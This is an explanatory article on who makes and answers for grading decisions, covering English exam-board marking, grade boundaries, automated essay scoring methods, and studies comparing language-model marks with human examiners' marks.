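# Who answers for a grade? Automated grading, credentials and human accountability

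## What is decided when a student is graded, and who decides it?

Grading is judging what a student knows or can do and recording that judgement in a form other people can use. Schools, universities and licensing bodies use grades to decide who moves up a year, who gets a university place and who may enter certain occupations. Software can now score an essay within seconds, and a statistical formula can assign grades without an essay. It therefore matters which grading decisions people make at present, and who those people are.

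In everyday use, "grading" covers four decisions. First, someone gives a piece of work a mark, the score for one answer or one paper. An examining body then converts marks into a grade, the category, such as A or B, that it reports for a whole course or examination. The same body usually awards a credential, meaning a qualification, certificate, degree or licence that others accept as proof of competence. Finally, a university or employer uses the credential to choose between people.

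England's school examinations separate these decisions to an unusual degree, which makes them easy to see. Students take GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to take A levels, a main route into university, at 18. Four exam boards (AQA, Cambridge OCR, Pearson and WJEC Eduqas) write the papers, mark them and award the qualifications. Ofqual, the state regulator, sets rules for the boards and checks that they follow them, but does no marking itself. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 1.3 million students in summer 2025, including those taking the smaller AS level, and more than 17 million scripts (a script is one student's answers to one paper). The boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts, or more than 230 scripts per contract, but the number of examiners was probably lower because one person can hold several contracts. The boards issued about 6.5 million results that August.

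### From script to mark

Suppose a student sits an A level paper in English language and literature in early June. According to Dickens's *Inside the exams factory*, an article in the newspaper Schools Week, the school then posts the script to the exam board, which cuts off the spine and scans the pages. Examiners read the answers on screen, though a small minority still work mainly on paper.

The board usually splits the script into separate questions. One examiner marks the same question for many students, so several people may judge a single script without any of them reading all of it. The board does this partly for speed, but Dickens cites Ofqual research from 2014 which found that splitting can also reduce the halo effect, where a marker's impression of one answer affects the score for the next.

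According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most examiners are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years in teaching and 10 in examining. The exam boards recruit and pay them. Examiners do not know the student's name or school. They work from a mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks (a rubric in American usage). Before they start, they must show on a sample of real answers that they can apply it to the required standard.

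Markers still need judgement when they have a mark scheme. Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking*, lists several things markers do, from matching an answer against an expected one to scrutinising and evaluating it. A one-word answer in biology may need little more than matching, while an essay on a poem needs evaluation. When a question gives students more freedom, their answers vary more and markers find it harder to stay consistent.

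The boards therefore check examiners while they work. Senior examiners pick out some real answers, agree a mark and a tolerance for each, and put these "seeds" into the examiner's queue unannounced. An examiner whose marks fall outside the tolerance may have to stop and retrain, and the board may re-mark the answers they have already marked. Where examiners mark on paper, a more senior examiner looks at samples instead. If an examiner's marking consistently departs from the standard in the same way, Ofqual allows the board to adjust their marks.

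Coursework is different because the student's own teacher often marks it. The board then checks a sample of the school's marked work, which is called moderation. If the teachers have been consistently too generous or too strict, the board changes the marks of every student in the school who did that coursework, including those whose work was not in the sample (Ofqual, 2026). So even when people do the marking, some students' final marks already come partly from a calculation.

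### From mark to grade

Our student's paper now has a total, say 61 out of 80. Whether that is an A or a B depends on the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. The boards don't set these until marking is nearly complete, because they cannot write papers of exactly equal difficulty every year. They lower the boundaries for a harder paper and raise them for an easier one, with the aim that an A should take the same standard of work as it did the year before.

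The board first uses statistics to identify provisional grade boundaries, comparing this year's candidates with earlier ones on measures that include their previous results (GCSE grades, for A levels). A panel of senior examiners then reads scripts on and around those marks and compares them with last year's. Dickens says the panel usually has four or five people. Cambridge Assessment's *A simple guide to marking and grading* lists their roles: a chair of examiners, who looks after standards across a subject area, a chief examiner for the whole qualification, and principal examiners for the individual papers. The panel only recommends boundaries, and the exam board finalises them, as Ofqual's *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains.

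After that, the grade is a matter of arithmetic, with nothing left to judge. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told schools in the regulator's *Message to school and college leaders* (2025) that grades then depend entirely on where a student's marks fall in relation to the boundaries, with no quota for any grade. No examiner looks at our student's work as a whole and judges it worth an A. Some people marked the answers and others set the boundary, quite possibly without seeing this script.

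Ofqual monitors how the boards set standards, which doesn't involve decisions about individual students. In GCSE English language and maths, it can require the boards to change a grade standard if a separate national test, taken by a sample of pupils each year, shows that attainment has changed.

### From grade to credential, and from credential to a place

Exam boards have some discretion in awarding qualifications, even though they issue results in very large numbers. On 13 August 2026 they issued 835,950 A level results to 320,505 students, according to Ofqual's *Qualification results in England* (2026). A board can add a few marks for a student who fell ill during the exam, or award the qualification to one who missed a paper for good reason. In summer 2025 the boards received more than 725,000 requests of this kind for GCSEs, AS and A levels and approved 96 per cent of them, according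 to Ofqual. A board can also hold back a result while it investigates suspected cheating. The board's name goes on the certificate, and a school that thinks a result is wrong must approach the board.

Someone else then decides what the grade does for the student. Most applicants to British universities hold conditional offers, which promise a place in return for certain grades. UCAS's *Confirmation and Clearing*, a guide from the national admissions service, says that universities and colleges decide whether an applicant has met the conditions. They may also accept someone who has missed them, or offer a different course. On results day in 2026 they accepted 446,690 applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite universities increase share as record numbers progress to HE* (2026). Among 18-year-olds, 228,990 got their first choice and 31,770 went to their insurance choice, the back-up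 they had named in case their grades fell short. Admissions staff take the grade as given and do not reread the exam scripts. A student can therefore lose a place in August because of a marking error in June that admissions staff did not make and could not spot.

### The same steps inside a university

In a university module, a single institution handles most of these roles. Under the *Marking grading and external scrutiny regulations* of LSI, a British higher-education institution, the module leader writes the assessment, works with a teaching and assessment team to mark it, and submits the papers for checking. The person who taught the material may therefore also have set the question and scored the answer, which could not happen with an A level exam paper.

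The University of Westminster's *Marking moderation and external scrutiny process chart 2026* (2026) has a second marker review a sample of the work, with its feedback and grades. If the second marker cannot confirm the marking, a third looks at the sample, and if the third cannot confirm it either, everything the first marker graded must be marked again. Loughborough University's *How does the University ensure marking is consistent with national standards?* describes a further check by external examiners, usually senior academics from other British universities, who normally see a sample across the range of results and must approve the final marks for the module. Formal boards complete the process, and the University of Sussex's *Examination board policy and procedure* provides for one tier of boards to deal with modules and another with progression and awards.

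An undergraduate who does not understand a mark can often ask the lecturer who gave it to explain, but an A level student's examiners are strangers, and most boards accept requests for a review only from the school. Anonymity protects the A level student from favouritism and grudges, but it also means that the examiners never have to explain their marks to the student.

### When the stakes are high

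A high-stakes decision has a large effect on a student's progress, admission, qualification or work. The stakes depend on how the mark is used and have little to do with the task itself. An essay on a poem carries almost no stakes in a January practice exam, but when the same essay is set in the real exam in June, falling one mark below the boundary can turn an A into a B and lose the student a place to study medicine.

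At university the equivalent is a failed compulsory module, which may stop a student from entering the final year or taking the degree. The consequences reach further in licensing. Some vocational qualifications that Ofqual regulates serve as a licence to practise. A door supervisor in England, for instance, needs a recognised qualification before applying for the licence that the job legally requires. A wrongful fail keeps a competent person out of work. The public is also at risk if someone who cannot do the job passes, which helps to explain why the allowances for illness may not apply here. Ofqual warns that a board might be unable to make them where a qualification confers a licence to practise or the candidate has to meet every criterion in full.

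### Would another marker agree, and would it matter?

Arguments about who or what should mark draw on two ideas from the theory of testing. The first is reliability, which means consistency. Ofqual's *Section J*, the glossary to its rulebook, defines it by whether the outcome would be the same if the assessment were repeated. For marking, this means whether another marker would agree.

Another marker would often have given a different grade. Dickens reports a 2018 Ofqual study that compared the grades students received with the "definitive" grade a principal examiner would have given. The two matched 96% of the time in maths, but only about half the time in English language and literature, our student's subject. Most grades were within one grade of the definitive one, which is reassuring about the system as a whole but less so for an applicant whose offer depends on that one grade. Anyone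 who proposes to replace human markers, or to insist on them, should take into account how often their grades differ from the definitive one.

The definitive grade is also just a senior colleague's judgement, so the study can show how closely markers follow their seniors but not whether the seniors are rewarding the right things. Whether they are is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports using a mark for its intended purpose. Marks must be reliable to be valid, since a score that changes with the marker is poor evidence of anything about the student, but reliability is not enough. If examiners marked essays by counting the words, any two of them would agree and the marks would be extremely reliable, but a university would learn almost nothing from them about whether an applicant could build an argument. Williamson applies the point to software, arguing that matching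 human marks is not enough to establish that a machine's marks are valid.

### Three things that go by the name of grading by algorithm

Public argument tends to use one phrase for three different arrangements. An automated grader is software that reads a student's work and produces a mark, using any of several techniques. It replaces the examiner who would have marked the work, but senior examiners can still set the grade boundaries and universities can still choose among applicants.

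A grade-setting formula assigns grades from data such as a school's past results, rather than from students' work. The authorities in England tried to use one in 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled the summer's exams. Ordinary boundary-setting draws on some of the same kinds of data, but uses them to help move a boundary for everyone who sat the paper, and each student's grade still depends on the marks for their own answers.

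Some software only advises. It might suggest a score to an examiner, flag an unusual answer, or check whether human markers are consistent. Ofqual's rules leave room for this kind of help but forbid using AI as the sole marker of a student's work. The boundary is less firm than it sounds, because an examiner who accepts every suggested score leaves most of the marking to the software.

In each arrangement, somebody may still be accountable, meaning that they must explain and justify the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Does a high-stakes grade need a human professional with that obligation, even where software marks as well as people do? Or can an institution answer for the grade well enough through testing, audit and appeal when no person has judged the work?

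## How does a machine arrive at a mark, and where do its marks already count?

Machines were marking exam answers long before schools had computers. IBM's test-scoring machines were in use by the 1940s, as Tian, Liu and colleagues recount in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025). Multiple-choice papers suit a machine because the people who write the questions also decide which options are right, so the machine only has to detect which box the student ticked. One-word answers are only slightly harder to mark. Williamson gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen". Once a senior examiner has decided whether to accept misspellings or the chemical symbol, programmers can write a rule that gives one mark for an accepted answer and none for anything else.

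Anyone can read such a rule and see why an answer got its mark. But good essays, and even good two-sentence explanations, take too many forms for a rule like this to cover. Developers have found four main ways to mark these answers by machine, which differ in how they build human judgement into the machine and in how much an exam board could later tell a student who asked about a mark.

### Engines that measure features

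ETS, the American non-profit organisation behind the TOEFL English test and the GRE (a test for entry to graduate school), has used an essay-marking engine called e-rater since 1999. To build an engine of this type, developers first collect essays that people have already scored. Software then measures each essay on a set of features the developers have chosen. In e-rater these include the proportion of errors in grammar and usage, the complexity of the vocabulary, and scores for organisation and development, according to ETS's *How the e-rater Engine Works*. A statistical procedure finds the weight for each feature that brings the engine's marks closest to the human ones. In the simplest version,

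mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement of the essay, each b is the weight on that measurement, and b₀ is a starting value. The engine applies the same formula to every new essay and rounds the result.

Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), writing about tests of second-language writing, say that automated scoring systems are meant to estimate the score a human rater would have given. The formula contains no mark scheme, so the scheme influences the mark only through the raters who followed it when they scored the training essays.

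An expert can work out exactly how much each measurement added to an essay's mark. *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?*, an article on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, gives e-rater's 2010 weights: 32% for organisation, 29% for development, 10% for mechanics such as spelling, and smaller amounts for the rest. ETS has added features since then. A breakdown like this fully explains a mark, though a student may not think the explanation is a good reason for it. In *About the e-rater Scoring Engine*, ETS acknowledges that the engine cannot read, and considers it suitable for essays that people would score on the quality of the writing and not on whether the claims are correct. An essay that said the French won at Waterloo might therefore lose no marks for the error.

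The same essay always gets the same mark. Bias can enter with the human scores, because weights that reproduce the raters' marks will reproduce their prejudices too. It can also come from the choice of features. Length is a standing temptation: a mark scheme may award nothing for it, but Williamson notes that including it can bring an engine's marks closer to human ones. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, reported notable gaps between the engine's average scores and human raters' for some demographic groups taking the GRE. (That is David Williamson. The author of the Ofqual paper is Joanna Williamson.)

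### Networks trained on marked answers

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers at every step. To train one as a marker, developers give it answers that people have already marked. The software turns each answer into numbers, predicts a mark, compares it with the human mark and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses which features of the text should count, so the network responds to whatever patterns went with high marks, which might be the quality of the explanation or might be long sentences.

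Developers cannot find out which by looking inside. They can edit an answer and see whether the mark changes, or use tools that highlight the words that most affect it, but Williamson warns that these tools can give misleading explanations. An exam board could therefore tell a student how often the network agrees with examiners, but would struggle to explain why this particular answer got 11. It could at least promise consistency, since a trained network gives the same answer the same mark each time. The board can also know exactly which scripts the network was trained on, so it can check those scripts, and the marks people gave them, for bias.

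Developers can avoid much of this work by starting from a language model, a network that someone has already trained on a vast amount of general text. BERT, which Google released for anyone to use, is a common choice. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on marked answers until it can sort new ones into the available marks. The fine-tuned model is no easier to explain than a network built from scratch. Bias can enter through the general text as well as the examiners' marks, and the board did not choose that text and cannot fully say what was in it. Williamson cautions that a fine-tuned model may not give the same answer the same mark twice, although it is more consistent than a model that writes out a mark in reply to an instruction.

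Training a machine to mark English exams is awkward because the boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out on students beforehand. When the scripts come in, there are no marked answers to train it on. A board could have examiners mark the first few thousand scripts and train a network on those, but it would have to build and test the network within a marking season of a few weeks.

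### A language model and a mark scheme

A general language model, of the kind behind a chatbot, can mark without any such training, which makes it attractive to a board that sets new questions every summer. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, tried this on answers to mock GCSE papers set by Medly AI, the company they work for. They sent each model the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark the answer using the scheme. The model had to reply with a single whole number. They used the same instruction for English, maths and three sciences, and marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120 depending on the model.

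In this design the mark scheme is at least used in a way an examiner would recognise, as a text to set beside the answer. Williamson cautions that putting it in the instruction does not make it part of the model. The model still calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, based on its training and the text so far, and usually selects one with some randomness. The same essay can therefore get 14 on one run and 15 on the next. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a new version of the model may still mark differently.

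Nobody has trained the model on past examiners' marks, so it does not learn their habits directly. Any bias it has comes mainly from its general training text, which the exam board did not select and cannot inspect.

Of the four designs, a prompted language model can most readily produce a justification in ordinary English. When asked, it will write a paragraph that quotes the answer and refers to the scheme, which a student would probably find more helpful than a table of weights. But the paragraph is more generated text, and nobody can confirm that it describes how the model reached the mark. Williamson reports that Casabianca and colleagues ranked human markers first for transparency and prompted language models last. The human lead is smaller than it sounds because, as Williamson also points out, people cannot give a complete and faithful account of their own decisions either.

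Some systems combine these methods. One combination that has worked well for short factual answers looks for a closely matching answer that an examiner has already marked, then copies its mark. An advantage is that a board could show the student the matching answer.

All of this assumes typed text, and most English exam scripts are still handwritten. The board would first need software to read the handwriting, or a model that can take in an image, as Fox and colleagues' models did. Systems that use language models to read handwriting tend to prefer common words and may correct an apparent slip without flagging it, which would give a weak speller undeserved marks for spelling.

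### One answer, marked twice

Suppose a two-mark exam question asks why bread dough rises. The mark scheme gives one mark for saying that yeast produces carbon dioxide, and one for saying that the gas gets trapped in the dough or makes it expand. A student writes: "The yeast gives off carbon dioxide and the bubbles get stuck in the dough." An examiner would give this answer both marks.

A small feature-based engine for this question might start every answer at 0.1. It might then add 0.7 for a mention of carbon dioxide, 0.2 for a mention of yeast, 0.6 for any word on a list that includes "trapped", "held" and "stuck", and 0.02 for each word. These weights are invented for the example. Our student's answer has 14 words, so the sum is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.28 = 1.88, which rounds to 2.

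Another student writes, "The carbon dioxide gives off yeast and the dough gets stuck in the bubbles." This is nonsense, but it has the same features and the same 14 words, so it also scores 1.88 and gets 2. A third student writes "Yeast makes a gas that puffs it up" and scores 0.46, which rounds to 0, although an examiner would probably give a mark for the expansion. A real engine would have many more features, and its designers could add one for word order, but only if they had thought of the problem.

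A prompted language model receives the question, the scheme and the first student's answer, and returns the number 2. It would very likely give the nonsense version nothing and give a mark to "puffs it up", because it responds to how the words fit together as well as to which words are there. If the board has set it up as Fox and colleagues did, however, the model returns only the number. One of their examples asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. The student worked through factor trees by hand and circled 42. Both examiners and the model gave 2 out of 2, but the model's reply doesn't show whether its mark depended on the working or only on the circled number.

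The small engine's mistakes are easy to trace and correct. The language model would probably make fewer mistakes on this question, but a board that suspected one would have much less information to investigate it with.

### Five ways to divide the marking

A testing body also has to decide what people will do. The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers list five arrangements in ITC/ATP's *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (2022), which they updated in 2025:

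1. Fully automated marking with no human review. Software marks every answer and its marks stand.
2. Fully automated marking with some human review. Software marks everything, and people look at a portion of the answers.
3. Partly automated marking. Software marks some answers and sends others to people, for instance the ones it tends to mark badly.
4. Combined marking. Every answer gets a mark from a person and a mark from the software.
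5. Fully human marking.

The guidelines are voluntary. They recommend that testing bodies decide how to use human and automated marking based on how well each performs and what is at stake, and that they explain their decision. A single exam can use several arrangements, because an engine may mark one question well and another badly.

Each arrangement that involves software leaves a problem to settle. Williamson asks, without answering, whether the board has to re-mark every script if people check a sample and find a bad mark that nobody can explain. Sending the difficult answers to people means that two students who sat the same paper have their work judged by different methods, and the standards will differ slightly unless the question has a plainly right answer.

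Combined marking avoids that, but the testing body has to pay a human marker every time. It can average the two marks, or feed the human mark into the engine's formula as one more feature. It can also count only human marks and use the software just to catch disagreements, which go to another person.

The line between some human review and none is less clear than it looks in the list. Many testing bodies employ statisticians who monitor patterns in machine marks, such as how hard each question proves to be, but who may not read any answers. Williamson leaves open how far that would count as human review. The question matters in England, where Ofqual bars AI from being the sole marker, and when a testing company assures applicants that people oversee its scoring.

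### Tests for admission

Automated marks already matter a great deal in English-language testing. Universities use these tests to decide whether an applicant's English is good enough for the course, and some governments accept them as evidence for a visa.

The Duolingo English Test is the clearest case. It takes about an hour online, and Duolingo tells teachers in its *Scoring Guide* (2026) that AI scores every answer. According to a page on Times Higher Education's student site, the models that score speaking and writing were trained on thousands of expert-rated samples. They assess content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar, as well as fluency and pronunciation in speech.

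Duolingo says that human proctors, with help from AI, review every test to ensure the integrity of the result. They are checking for cheating, not giving a second opinion on the essay, so the marking itself appears to be fully automated, with people involved in the training and security. Unlike an A level grade, a Duolingo score reaches universities with a sample of the applicant's writing and speech, so an admissions tutor who doubts the score can read or listen to some of the evidence.

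TOEFL has moved in the same direction, though how far is less clear. ETS launched a new version on 21 January 2026. More than 13,000 institutions accept the test, according to Agrawal's *TOEFL iBT Updates Coming January 2026*, a notice on an ETS site. ETS says in its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) that its AI engine will score the speaking and writing responses. It adds that human ratings remain "a critical component" because they train the engine and provide oversight.

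According to TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, a human rater and an engine traditionally both scored every response. The article quotes an ETS document that describes a smaller role for people, in which AI handles most of the scoring and human raters review a sample. A later update to the article says that, according to reliable sources, nothing had changed. *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a notice about the new test from Sabancı University in Turkey, says that both human raters and an AI engine evaluate the responses. ETS's page about e-rater also describes human ratings alongside the engine, but it names writing tasks that the 2026 test no longer contains.

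ETS's own account of the new test deserves the most weight, and it is consistent with automated marking with some human review. But in that account ETS does not tell teachers what share of responses a person hears or reads, or which score counts if that person's score differs from the engine's. An applicant who misses a university's requirement by half a band would want to know both.

The GRE is the usual example of a scoring engine working alongside a human. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) set out a rule for its essays that used the engine, e-rater, only as a check, so no applicant's result included any points from the software. A person and e-rater each scored the essay. If the two scores were close enough, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores.

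ETS describes the present arrangement more vaguely. The scoring section of its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), written for universities, says that essays are judged on a six-point scale, "including receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine". "Including" implies that the engine is not the only scorer, but the section mentions no human rater and gives no rule for disagreements. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* adds that trained analysts, using software that detects similar essays, and experienced content experts review every response. It then refers readers to ETS's policy on cancelling scores, which suggests that the reviewers are looking for copied work. ETS's e-rater page still says that the engine is used with human ratings for the GRE. People probably still mark the essays, but a university reading the current guide could not tell how much of an applicant's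 essay score came from a person.

### State school tests

American states test very large numbers of schoolchildren in a short period, which makes software attractive. Texas now uses an engine to score most written answers in its state tests and sends a portion to people. TIMSS, an international study that compares pupils' maths and science performance across countries, divides scoring between software and people by question. Its *Automated and Human Scoring* (2024) distinguishes algorithms trained on expert-scored answers from AI that applies the scoring guidelines directly. TIMSS keeps human scorers for some questions because pupils' answers vary too widely for software to process reliably. Nobody's university place depends on TIMSS, so its organisers face no pressure from individual candidates and keep human scorers to make the statistics accurate.

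### Teachers and lecturers

Teachers and lecturers can start using software to mark work without a decision from any testing body. The best recent figure for American universities comes from a November 2025 survey of 1,057 faculty members by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, in which only 11% used AI to grade "at some level". That phrase could cover both someone who tried AI on one quiz and someone who uses it for every essay. Hall (2026) cites the survey in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, a Chronicle of Higher Education report that the software company Watermark paid for.

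Hall also cites Anthropic's analysis of 74,000 conversations that users with higher-education email addresses had with its chatbot Claude in May and June 2025. About 7% of these conversations involved assessing students' performance, but this figure does not measure the share of lecturers who do this. Hall expected both figures to rise as AI grading tools were added to the systems that universities already use to run their courses.

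Individual lecturers have made very different choices. Panagiotis Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, used an AI voice agent to give 36 students an oral exam and three language models to grade the transcripts. Ipeirotis and a teaching assistant also graded them, so this was combined marking, set up by the lecturer for a single class. Cameron Blevins, a historian at the University of Colorado Denver, ran three old student essays through an AI grader in 2024 and got mostly similar grades and comments. Blevins has still not used one on a class, and doubts whether matching the grades settles the question of what grading is for.

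In schools, Tian and colleagues asked 19 teachers in Washington state to try an AI grading platform in their own classrooms during a seven-week pilot in 2025. Students handed in 936 pieces of work, and in the median class, AI graded 92% of submissions. The figure is weak evidence about teachers in general, because these teachers had agreed to test the product and students could also start the AI grading themselves. The marks often counted for little, since just over half of the 13 teachers who returned a survey had used the platform for formative work, which is meant to help students improve.

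Several teachers preferred the AI's written comments to its scores. A marine biology teacher had set an assessment out of 10 and found that the AI had marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher saw it take off points for things not in the rubric. In an English class, students could not understand why such positive comments came with such a low score, and they asked their teacher whether the grade was right.

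## Are machine marks as accurate and as fair as human marks?

The students in that English class could not check their grades against an answer key, because essays don't have one. Researchers who test marking software have the same problem, so they usually compare its marks with human marks. To interpret that comparison, it helps to know how closely two human markers would agree.

### How far examiners agree

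The best evidence from England comes from seeds, the pre-marked answers that exam boards slip into examiners' queues. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them on seeds, for *Marking consistency metrics*, the 2018 Ofqual study that found definitive grades far more common in maths than in English. For each question, they measured how far examiners' marks tended to fall above or below the senior examiners' mark, and how widely those marks varied. They then combined the questions to calculate how often a student would land on the wrong side of a grade boundary.

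Subjects differ partly because some answers have more than one legitimate mark, although the boards record only one. The spacing of the grade boundaries matters too. If students' marks on an exam are close together, the boundaries are also close together, so a two-mark error changes more grades than it would on an exam where the marks are more spread out.

Whole qualifications are more reliable than single papers, since a generous mark on one question often cancels a harsh mark on another. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports earlier Ofqual figures for single papers, in which the chance of getting the definitive grade was just over 62% in history and more than 85% in physics. But many students need several grades. According to *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, an article from the higher-education think tank HEPI, about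 81 in 100 candidates taking maths, further maths and physics at A level would get the definitive grade in all three, compared with about 20 in 100 for English language, English literature and history.

In a letter to an MP, Ofqual (2025) said that marking was generally good and comparable with marking in other countries. This is compatible with HEPI's calculation, because examiners in other countries also disagree. For answers worth about six marks, markers in the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed gave exactly the same mark between 46% and 75% of the time, and English examiners fell within that range.

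None of these figures shows whether examiners favour particular kinds of student. To test that, researchers have to give markers identical work and change only what they are told about the student. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali registered such an experiment in the AEA RCT Registry as *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026). They planned to give each of 3,000 teachers one real handwritten script with a randomly chosen student name on it. A third of the teachers would mark alone, a third would have an ordinary AI chatbot, and a third would have an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh advice. The registration reports no results, but the design could show how much a student's name affects the mark and whether AI advice increases or reduces that effect.

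The study could not show whether neat handwriting earns extra marks, because the researchers do not vary the handwriting. It also could not show whether the order of marking matters, because each teacher marks only one script. English exam boards already hide names from examiners, but handwriting stays visible on a scanned page, and a teacher marking coursework usually knows whose it is.

### A measure of agreement

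Counting how often two markers give the same mark treats a difference of one mark and a difference of ten alike. Most studies of automated marking therefore use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It squares the difference between the two marks on each answer, so that a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the markers ÷ average squared difference if their marks were paired at random)

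Identical marks give 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the invented example below, five students answer a question worth 5 marks, and each marker is compared with Examiner A.

| Student | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average squared difference from A | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
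| The same, with marks paired at random | – | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| QWK with A | – | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0 |

B and C each differ from A by two marks in total, but C scores lower because both marks fell on one student. The machine gives everybody 3. It is never more than two marks out and its average is exactly right, but its QWK is zero because its marks don't show who did better.

QWK also depends on how much the students differ in ability. Suppose A had given marks of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and B had given 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2. B would still differ from A by one mark on two answers, but the QWK would drop from 0.88 to 0.17. QWK will therefore tend to be higher in a study whose students range from very weak to excellent than in one whose students are much alike, even if the marking is equally careful. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

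### Two studies that seem to conflict

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, is the more sceptical of two large studies from 2026. Psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, 125 in all, volunteered 761 essays that academics had already marked for their degrees. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays, kept the best version for each model, and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

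The combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The average gap was about 5 marks out of 100 at the first two universities and about 8 at the third. Every model gave several marks fewer than the human to an essay the human had marked at 75, a solid first, and several marks more to an essay the human had marked at 50. The models also gave slightly higher marks to essays that were longer or had complex sentences or a wide vocabulary, though these features had almost no connection with the human marks.

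A few weeks later Fox and colleagues published much more favourable results from Medly AI's mock GCSE papers. Two examiners had independently marked each of 32,534 answers. For each subject, the researchers averaged a model's QWK with the two examiners and compared that average with the examiners' QWK with each other. In English, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.75 against the examiners' 0.65. The best models also scored higher than the examiners in maths (0.86 to 0.84) and in the sciences (0.74 to 0.69).

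Medly sells tools of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, though it has released part of the data for others to check. The English result is the least certain of the three because it is based on 899 answers to only eight questions.

A machine can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other without being a better judge than either. Each examiner's mark combines a view that most examiners would share with personal factors, such as tiredness or a dislike of melodrama. Two examiners can disagree because of either one's personal factors, whereas a machine that gives roughly the average examiner's mark disagrees with an examiner mainly because of that examiner's own. If the effects of these factors are independent and equally large, a marker who always gave the average examiner's mark would score about 0.79 against examiners who score 0.65 against each other.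 GPT-5.5 scored a little lower, at 0.75, which is good evidence that it is a steady second marker but not that its marks are valid.

### What may account for the difference

| | OpRaise | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 761 long essays for 87 assignments | 32,534 answers to 328 questions |
| Human mark | One moderated mark | Two independent marks |
| Instructions to the model | Best of 27 versions | One line, with the mark scheme |
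| Main comparison | Same degree class or not | Agreement between two examiners |
| QWK of machine with human | 0.33 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.86 (best models) |

The headline figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. On the Cambridge essays the machines' QWK was 0.61, not far below the 0.65 between Medly's two English examiners. OpRaise describes the Cambridge figure as close to what two human markers would achieve. But no second academic independently marked the essays for the study, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have matched the degree class more than 63% of the time. The figures of 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan are harder to excuse.

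Prompting is unlikely to explain why the machines did worse on university work, since OpRaise put far more work into its instructions than Fox and colleagues did. The choice of models probably isn't the main reason either. Fox and colleagues used some slightly newer models, but found small, cheap ones agreed with examiners about as well as large ones.

The task and the mark scheme are more likely explanations. A GCSE question comes with a scheme written for that question. Even a 40-mark story is split into 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, with a description of each level. A university rubric often has to cover many possible essays, and may distinguish a good essay from an outstanding one with little more than the words "good" and "outstanding". A lecturer can interpret those words using years of marking experience that a model lacks.

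The spread of marks also matters. Fox and colleagues chose answers from the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK. Among the universities, Cambridge had the narrowest range of marks and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. The researchers suspect that this explains the difference in accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. If nearly every essay deserves a middling mark, a machine that gives middling marks will often be right. But a narrow range should also have lowered Cambridge's QWK, as in the example of 2s and 3s, yet it was the highest of the three. Something else must have raised it, and the type of assessment may be part of the explanation, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework.

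Part of the pull towards the middle comes from using a single human mark as the reference, and would appear even if people had done all the marking. Some essays get 75 only because the marker was feeling generous, so a second person would, on average, give the essays marked 75 a lower mark. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the models also used a narrower range of marks overall. On OpRaise's scale, where 1 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the human ones, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82. A marker with no quirks would also use a slightly narrower range than real examiners do, but probably not one as narrow as 0.47.

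The harm done by a machine that avoids high or low marks depends on how the institution sets its grade boundaries. An exam board sets them after marking, so it could place them closer together, but each remaining error would then be more likely to change a grade. British universities normally set them in advance, with a first starting at 70. With fixed boundaries, a machine that avoids high marks will turn firsts into upper seconds, and one that avoids low marks may pass work that should fail.

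Stronger models have appeared since both studies, and neither result shows how well the newer models mark. OpRaise's advice that universities should test a system on their own assignments would apply to these models too.

### Essays, equations and repeat runs

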